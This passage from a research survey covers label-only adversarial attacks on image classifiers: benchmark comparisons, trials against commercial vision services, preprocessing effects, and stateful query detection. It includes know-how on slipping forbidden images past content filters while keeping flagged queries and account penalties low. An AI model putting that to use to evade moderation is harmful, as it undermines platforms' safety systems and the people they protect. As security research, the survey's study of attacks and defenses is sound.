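| A | Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet | 1,000 | Median L2 2.78 |
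| A | OPT | CIFAR-10, ResNet | 1,000 | Median L2 2.07 |
| A | HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10, ResNet | 1,000 | Median L2 0.56 |
| B | Boundary Attack | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | Median L2 36.9 |
| B | OPT | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | Median L2 33.6 |
| B | HopSkipJump | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | Median L2 9.75 |
| C | OPT | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Up to 10,000 | 9.2% within L∞ 0.05 |
| C | Sign-OPT | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Up to 10,000 | 22.5% within L∞ 0.05 |
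| C | HopSkipJump | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Up to 10,000 | 12.7% within L∞ 0.05 |
| C | RayS | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Up to 10,000 | 98.8% within L∞ 0.05 |
| C | ADBA | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Up to 10,000 | 97.9% within L∞ 0.05 |
| C | ADBA-md | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Up to 10,000 | 99.3% within L∞ 0.05 |
| D | Best contest entry | 64 × 64 photographs, five defended models | 1,000 | Median L2 1.6 |

The contest's 1.6 looks worse than HopSkipJump's 0.56 on CIFAR-10, but the contest entry faced the five best defenses and HopSkipJump an ordinary network.

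In test C, RayS needed a median of 721 queries and ADBA-md 273, so comparing directions without measuring them saved well over half of the queries. The 12.7 percent for HopSkipJump is hard to believe, because when Chen and colleagues tested an L∞ version on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, its median L∞ distance was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. More than half of the photographs were therefore well inside the 0.05 limit with half the queries that Wang and colleagues allowed. The two groups used differently trained versions of the network, which may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues may also have run the version of HopSkipJump that minimizes L2 distance. Whatever the explanation, when researchers test their own attack against rival attacks, the results are weak evidence of how large the improvement is.

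#### An independent benchmark

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 label-only attacks under the same conditions. Its ImageNet tests used 1,000 photographs, one per class, and allowed changes of up to 0.03 in L∞ distance or 3 in L2 distance. Untargeted attacks could make 10,000 queries and targeted attacks 100,000, because most targeted attacks would have failed on every image with only 10,000. The ranking of the attacks did not change when the tests were repeated on five random sets of photographs.

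Between 2017 and 2022, attacks became more successful and needed fewer queries. CISA had the highest success rate and used the fewest queries in all four settings (targeted and untargeted, L∞ and L2). RayS was the best of the attacks based on random search. In untargeted L∞ attacks on a ResNet-50, CISA reduced the size of the change to the image fastest at first. RayS also reduced it quickly, as did SFA, an attack that reverses the signs of randomly chosen changes. QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA made good progress at similar rates, while OPT and Sign-OPT still had large changes after many queries.

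The benchmark results support two of the inventors' claims, that RayS is much faster than OPT and Sign-OPT at L∞ attacks and that attacks derived from HopSkipJump work well. The benchmark doesn't include SurFree, CGBA, CAB or ADBA, so the evidence for those still comes from their inventors' own tests.

Zheng and colleagues found newer designs such as ConvNeXt and the Vision Transformer harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They also resized ImageNet photographs to between 32 and 400 pixels a side and found that attacks succeeded less often on the smaller images. They attributed this to attacks having to go farther to reach the decision boundary when they have fewer dimensions to work in. The contest's small images gave attackers fewer directions to search, but probably also required larger changes.

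### Surrogates and the newest attacks

CISA combines label-only search with a surrogate model. Zheng and colleagues credit this combination for CISA's lead and consider it the most promising approach. The contest's winning teams relied on the same combination five years earlier.

The dimension formula helps explain why using a surrogate's gradient works so well. Suppose that gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's true normal (the number is invented). An attacker using only random directions on a contest-sized image would need about 1,900 labels to reach 0.3 in a single estimate. Adding 100 labels in random directions to the surrogate's gradient raises the cosine only from 0.30 to 0.31. Under a limit of 1,000 queries, a moderately good surrogate therefore gives a better estimate of the normal than spending every query on random directions. The attacker still needs labels to find the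 boundary and check the result.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* makes this combination systematic.

This 2025 paper extends the OPT line of attacks. It approximates the true gradient by projecting it onto the space spanned by surrogate gradients and random directions. This saves many queries when the surrogate is good and does little harm when it is poor.

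Work on the same search continues. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) aims to reach a small distance in fewer rounds. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses no surrogate models and seeks a more efficient way to estimate the sign of the gradient. The newest, *GuidedRay* (September 2026), focuses on targeted attacks and seeks more varied search directions for them. BlackboxBench covers attacks only up to 2023, so it doesn't show how these newer attacks compare with CISA.

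### Randomized and adversarially trained models

The contest excluded models that answer at random, and HopSkipJump in its original form would have performed poorly against them. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly changed 5 percent of a model's labels on MNIST, the median size of HopSkipJump's changes to the images grew from 0.006 to 0.022. The main problem is the halving search, because one wrong answer sends it to the wrong part of the line. The search takes about 15 queries on an MNIST image, so with 5 percent errors more than half of all searches contain at least one wrong answer. The estimate of the normal is much less fragile. By their formula, it needs only about 23 percent more labels to make up for this much noise.

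Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' attack, PopSkipJump, replaces the halving search with a statistical one. It keeps a running estimate of where the boundary lies and how noisy the labels are, chooses the most informative query each time, and then calculates how many labels the next estimate needs. Its median stayed at 0.006 even with 10 percent of the labels wrong. They conclude that several randomized defenses offer almost no extra protection against label-only attacks. Zheng and colleagues partly agree, having found that adding random noise to each input mainly made attacks use more queries and lowered their success rates only a little.

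HopSkipJump worked much better against defensive distillation than against adversarial training. Chen and colleagues tested it on two defended MNIST networks, allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value. It fooled the network with defensive distillation on 86 percent of the images after 1,000 queries and 99 percent after 50,000. It fooled the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues on only 11 percent after 50,000. Because the attack uses only labels, it could get around the masked gradients of defensive distillation, but it was much less effective against adversarial training, which had moved the decision boundary itself.

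The white-box BIM attack did slightly worse on the adversarially trained network, at 7.4 percent, which may be a mild sign of masked gradients.

On ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues tried targeted attacks on two adversarially trained ResNets. OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image, QEBA and the other descendants of HopSkipJump succeeded on about 40 percent, and RayS and SFA succeeded on more than 70 percent. These last figures may overstate the weakness of adversarial training, because one of the two networks had been trained only against changes of at most 1/255 per value, while the attacks were allowed changes more than seven times as large. Overall, adversarial training lowered success rates considerably but left the number of queries about the same. An attack's success on ordinary networks is therefore a poor predictor of its success against models like the contest's winners.

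### The contest's influence

The organizers wanted to encourage attacks that use only labels, and many followed, but this line of research had begun before the contest. The Boundary Attack appeared seven months before the contest opened, the attack by Ilyas and colleagues three months before, and OPT the month it opened. Guo and colleagues published their work on low-frequency noise while the contest was running. Research on adversarial examples as a whole was already growing fast.

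Most of the later attacks build on this earlier work. Sign-OPT directly extends OPT, and RayS and ADBA search over directions in the same way. HopSkipJump is based on the Boundary Attack and older mathematics on optimizing a function without its gradient. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, presents HopSkipJump as an improvement on the Boundary Attack. QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA then built on HopSkipJump.

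Chen and colleagues don't cite the contest. They justify small query budgets by the cost of queries and the limits of commercial services, such as the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service allowed. They probably knew of the contest, since they thank Nicolas Papernot, one of its organizers, for his comments. They also discuss *Guessing Smart*, which grew out of ttbrunner's entry, but mainly to point out that HopSkipJump doesn't need a surrogate. Wang and colleagues cite the Boundary Attack and *Guessing Smart* but not the contest.

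A smaller group of attacks did come out of the contest entries. It includes *Guessing Smart* and the evolutionary attack, which Dong and colleagues developed from csy530216's random walk. CAB and CISA are also connected to the entries, at least through the people involved. Shi and Han worked on both and also wrote *Curls & Whey*, which matches the Tianjin team's entry. CISA later ranked first in an independent benchmark. This is the best evidence that the contest had a lasting effect on attacks, though Shi and Han might have worked on the Boundary Attack without the contest.

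The contest most plausibly influenced attacks that combine surrogates with label queries, since it gave several teams a reason to try this at the same time against strong defenses. It had less lasting use as a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues test transfer attacks on the 1,000 images from the 2017 contest, but for label-only attacks they use ordinary ImageNet photographs and CIFAR-10.

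## Tests on deployed image classifiers

The contest's organizers let attackers see only a model's labels because they thought deployed systems seldom reveal more. Researchers have tried the Boundary Attack and ttbrunner's biased version of it on commercial image-recognition services, which gives some idea of how realistic the contest was.

### Clarifai

In 2017, Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two models that the company Clarifai offers over the internet. One model recognizes more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. The researchers chose photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped them to a square, resized them to 100 by 100 pixels and checked that the model named them correctly. Clarifai returned a list of names with confidence scores for each image, but the researchers passed only the top name to the attack. An attack succeeded if Clarifai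 returned a different name or none at all.

The paper shows ten adversarial images, five for each model, but reports no success rate or query count. For most images, the average squared change per pixel value was between 0.001 and 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to changing every value by about 8 to 26 on a scale from 0 to 255. Changes of this size to a contest photograph would give an L2 distance of 3.5 to 11, compared with 1.6 for the best untargeted entry. Brendel and colleagues describe most of the images as close to indistinguishable from the originals, which seems generous for the upper end of this range. For a few logos, including those of Shell and SAP, the change was as small as on the undefended ImageNet networks.

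"Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks: Reliable Attacks Against Black-Box Machine Learning Models" concludes that Clarifai's models were harder to attack than networks such as VGG-19. That may be true, but an attack that stops early to save queries also leaves large changes in the image, so the size of the changes alone doesn't show that the models were more robust.

### Google Cloud Vision

*Guessing Smart* describes a trial of the biased Boundary Attack on Google Cloud Vision, using two photographs. The service returns a list of labels with scores, and the researchers didn't know every label it could return. They therefore defined success by a test of the words in the returned list and gave the attack only the yes-or-no result.

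The goal for one photograph was to make the service label a person as a bear. The top label had to contain the word "bear", and none of the labels could contain "person", "face", "facial expression" or "skin". After 346 queries, the service returned "Bear" at 65 percent, "Carnivore" at 55 percent and "Grizzly Bear" at 53 percent. The other photograph was a street scene that the service had labeled "Pedestrian" at 91 percent. The goal was to remove the words "pedestrian", "person", "walking", "head" and "clothes" from the labels. After 1,000 queries, all five words were gone, and the top labels were "Vehicle" and "Car".

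The paper describes the size of the changes only in words. It calls the change to the first photograph visible but small enough to fool an unsuspecting person, and makes a similar claim about the second. It reports no test with human viewers.

### How much a few images can show

These 12 images show that a label-only attack can fool a commercial service whose network and training data the attacker doesn't know. The Google trial also shows that 1,000 queries, the contest's limit, can be enough. Neither trial shows how often such attacks succeed. Even if the researchers had picked the two Google photographs at random, an attack that works only 22 percent of the time would succeed on both in about one trial out of 20. Both trials are several years old, and the companies may have replaced the models since.

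In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) later used 200 images to test RayS, which changes every pixel value by the same amount, against an unnamed commercial detector of nudity and adult content. The detector rates each image from 1 ("highly unlikely") to 5 ("highly likely"), and they counted a 4 or 5 as a detection. After 225 queries, the median change was a noticeable 32 out of 255. Against a ResNet-50 in the laboratory, RayS had reached 8 out of 255 with 328 queries.

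Debenedetti and colleagues think rounding probably explains the difference. The detector accepts only 8-bit images, so RayS can't measure any improvement smaller than 1/255. In the laboratory, it measures distances about four times as finely. Many other label-only attacks also rely on steps too small for an 8-bit image, so their laboratory distances are probably smaller than they would achieve against real services.

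### Labels or scores

Clarifai and Google both returned confidence scores, although Brendel and colleagues argued in 2017 that such scores are "rarely accessible" in real applications. The researchers had to withhold the scores from their own attacks. The adult-content detector returned a rating on a five-step scale, not just a yes or no. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, write that computer vision services frequently return scores for their top labels, but they cite only two, one of them Clarifai.

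The organizers' claim is more convincing for systems that act on an image instead of describing it. A social network's filter publishes or blocks a photograph, and a phone's face recognition unlocks the phone or doesn't. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any security-critical system would return confidence scores. The label-only setting is therefore probably realistic for filters and locks, but the published trials don't test it on them. Those described above all used services that sell image recognition, which have little reason to treat an odd query as an attack.

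### Resizing, cropping and compression

A service may shrink, crop or compress a photograph before classifying it. The contest fixed the image size at 64 by 64 pixels, so attackers didn't have to guess how a service would resize or crop their images.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, put such steps in front of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Suppose a service shrinks a photograph from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by keeping one pixel in every 21. Changes to the other 20 pixels have no effect on the label, so an attacker who doesn't know about the shrinking wastes most of each change. An attacker who does know can search only among the pixels that count. The table gives the average L2 distance that untargeted HopSkipJump reached in each case:

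| Step before the classifier | Attacker doesn't know the step | Attacker knows the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224, blending neighboring pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 16 levels per value | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

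When the preprocessing step was rounding or compression, an attacker who knew the step found adversarial images closer to the original photographs than when there was no preprocessing, possibly because the distortion already moves some photographs toward the decision boundary.

Sitawarin and colleagues describe the worst case, in which the L2 distance rose from 3.6 to 25.5, as a sevenfold loss of effectiveness. This overstates what a viewer would notice, because the larger photograph has 21 times as many pixel values, and the same change per value gives an L2 distance 4.6 times as large. The typical change per value grew only from 2.4 to 3.7 out of 255, and it didn't grow at all when the service resized by keeping single pixels. Knowing the preprocessing step still helped the attacker, cutting the distance on the large photographs to about a quarter.

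Extra queries did not make up for not knowing the step. In targeted tests with QEBA, the distance leveled off after about 10,000 queries, and the attacker who didn't know the step never matched the one who did.

The paper concludes that getting the preprocessing right matters more than using a stronger attack. Its results clearly support this for shrinking, where even the weakest attack with knowledge of the preprocessing beat the strongest one without it, but not for cropping, where HopSkipJump reached a distance of 4.2 without that knowledge and Sign-OPT reached only 5.8 with it. The knowledge also helps less when a service combines several preprocessing steps, as many do. In three such combinations, it reduced QEBA's distance by 20 to 46 percent.

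An attacker can identify a service's preprocessing by guessing a step and checking the guess with test queries. In *Preprocessors Matter!*, Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on models hosted online by Hugging Face, with ten models per experiment. Identifying an arbitrary resizing took 632 queries on average, but only about 50 when they considered just the common settings. The 632 queries would use up most of the contest's limit for one photograph, but an attacker needs to make them only once per service. These results suggest that unknown preprocessing delays attacks more than it prevents them. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, from 2022, similarly reports that most defenses for the resizing step fail when an attacker targets that step and the classifier together.

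Compression can also spoil an adversarial image after the attack has finished, for example when a website compresses an upload. Panebianco and colleagues tested this with score-based attacks on a ResNet they ran themselves in place of a remote service. They made adversarial images of cats that the network labeled "dog", then saved them as JPEGs. The "dog" score stayed within 0.05 of its original value for 2 percent of the images made with SimBA, 15 percent of those made with Square Attack, and 19 percent of those made with the team's own attack. The last two attacks make coarser or smoother changes, which compression removes less easily. The test is strict, because an image whose score drops by more than 0.05 may still fool the network.

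### What a flagged query costs

The contest counted all queries equally. For someone trying to get a forbidden image past a filter, they aren't equal. If the filter lets a test image through, little happens, but if it flags the image, the service may restrict or close the account. Debenedetti and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

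To measure this, they attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and counted a query as flagged if the network still gave the photograph's original label. The table shows the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10 or, in the last two rows, a median L∞ distance of 8 out of 255:

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
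| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump (L∞) | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS (L∞) | 328 | 244 | 74% |

The Boundary Attack has the highest share of flagged queries because most of its random steps fail, and every failed step is flagged. In attacks that use binary search to find the boundary, about half of the search queries land on the wrong side.

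Halving is the quickest way to find the boundary, but a slower search can cause fewer flags. With 1,000 possible positions, halving takes about ten queries, of which about five get flagged. A search that starts on the harmless side and moves one position at a time may take hundreds of queries, but only the last gets flagged.

OPT needs the most queries in the table, but it gains the most from the slower search because nearly all of those queries go into measuring distances. With that search, its flagged queries fell from 4,975 to 686, fewer than HopSkipJump's 953, but it made about 350 times as many harmless queries, or roughly 1.7 million. By the cost formula, this version of OPT beats ordinary HopSkipJump only if a flag costs more than about 6,000 times as much as a harmless query. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that the true ratio is between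 1,000 and 10,000, so either attack could be cheaper.

Modifying RayS is much easier to justify, because the modified version needed 103 flagged queries instead of 244 and only about 60 more queries in total. On the commercial detector, it reduced the flagged queries from 172 to 79. Even 79 is a lot for a single image, since Meta at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations.

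Transfer attacks look even better by this measure than they did in the contest. Petuum-CMU's winning targeted attack, as published, makes only three queries per photograph, so it could cause at most three flags for each one. But training a surrogate on a private filter's answers would also cause flags.

### Detecting streams of similar queries

A service can also check for long runs of similar images, a defense the contest excluded by requiring models to be stateless. In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner argued in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that a company hosting a classifier can judge each query in light of earlier ones. Later detectors, such as Blacklight, compare compact fingerprints of incoming images with those of earlier ones.

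These detectors catch standard attacks well, but other researchers have since evaded several of them with attacks designed to do so. The detectors can also raise false alarms when harmless images resemble each other, as successive stills from a security camera do.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to reduce the false alarms with an extra check. Their detector first picks out groups of similar images, then looks at how the model's scores change from one image to the next. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores follow a pattern that the researchers don't expect in camera stills. The company can run this check even if it shows users only labels, because it has the scores.

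In its inventors' tests, which included the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, the detector caught up to 100 percent of attacks and raised false alarms in at most 6 percent of harmless cases. They report corresponding figures of 97 and 42 percent for the other leading detectors. They also report that their detector withstood one attack designed to evade such detectors. These results all come from the inventors, and earlier detectors also looked strong until other people attacked them.

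A false alarm rate of 6 percent could be too high for a busy service. Suppose the service checks 10,000 harmless series of queries and ten attacks. At these rates, the detector would catch all ten attacks but could flag 600 harmless series, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would point to attacks. A company could use such alarms to slow an account or ask for a human review, but it could hardly close every account that triggers one.
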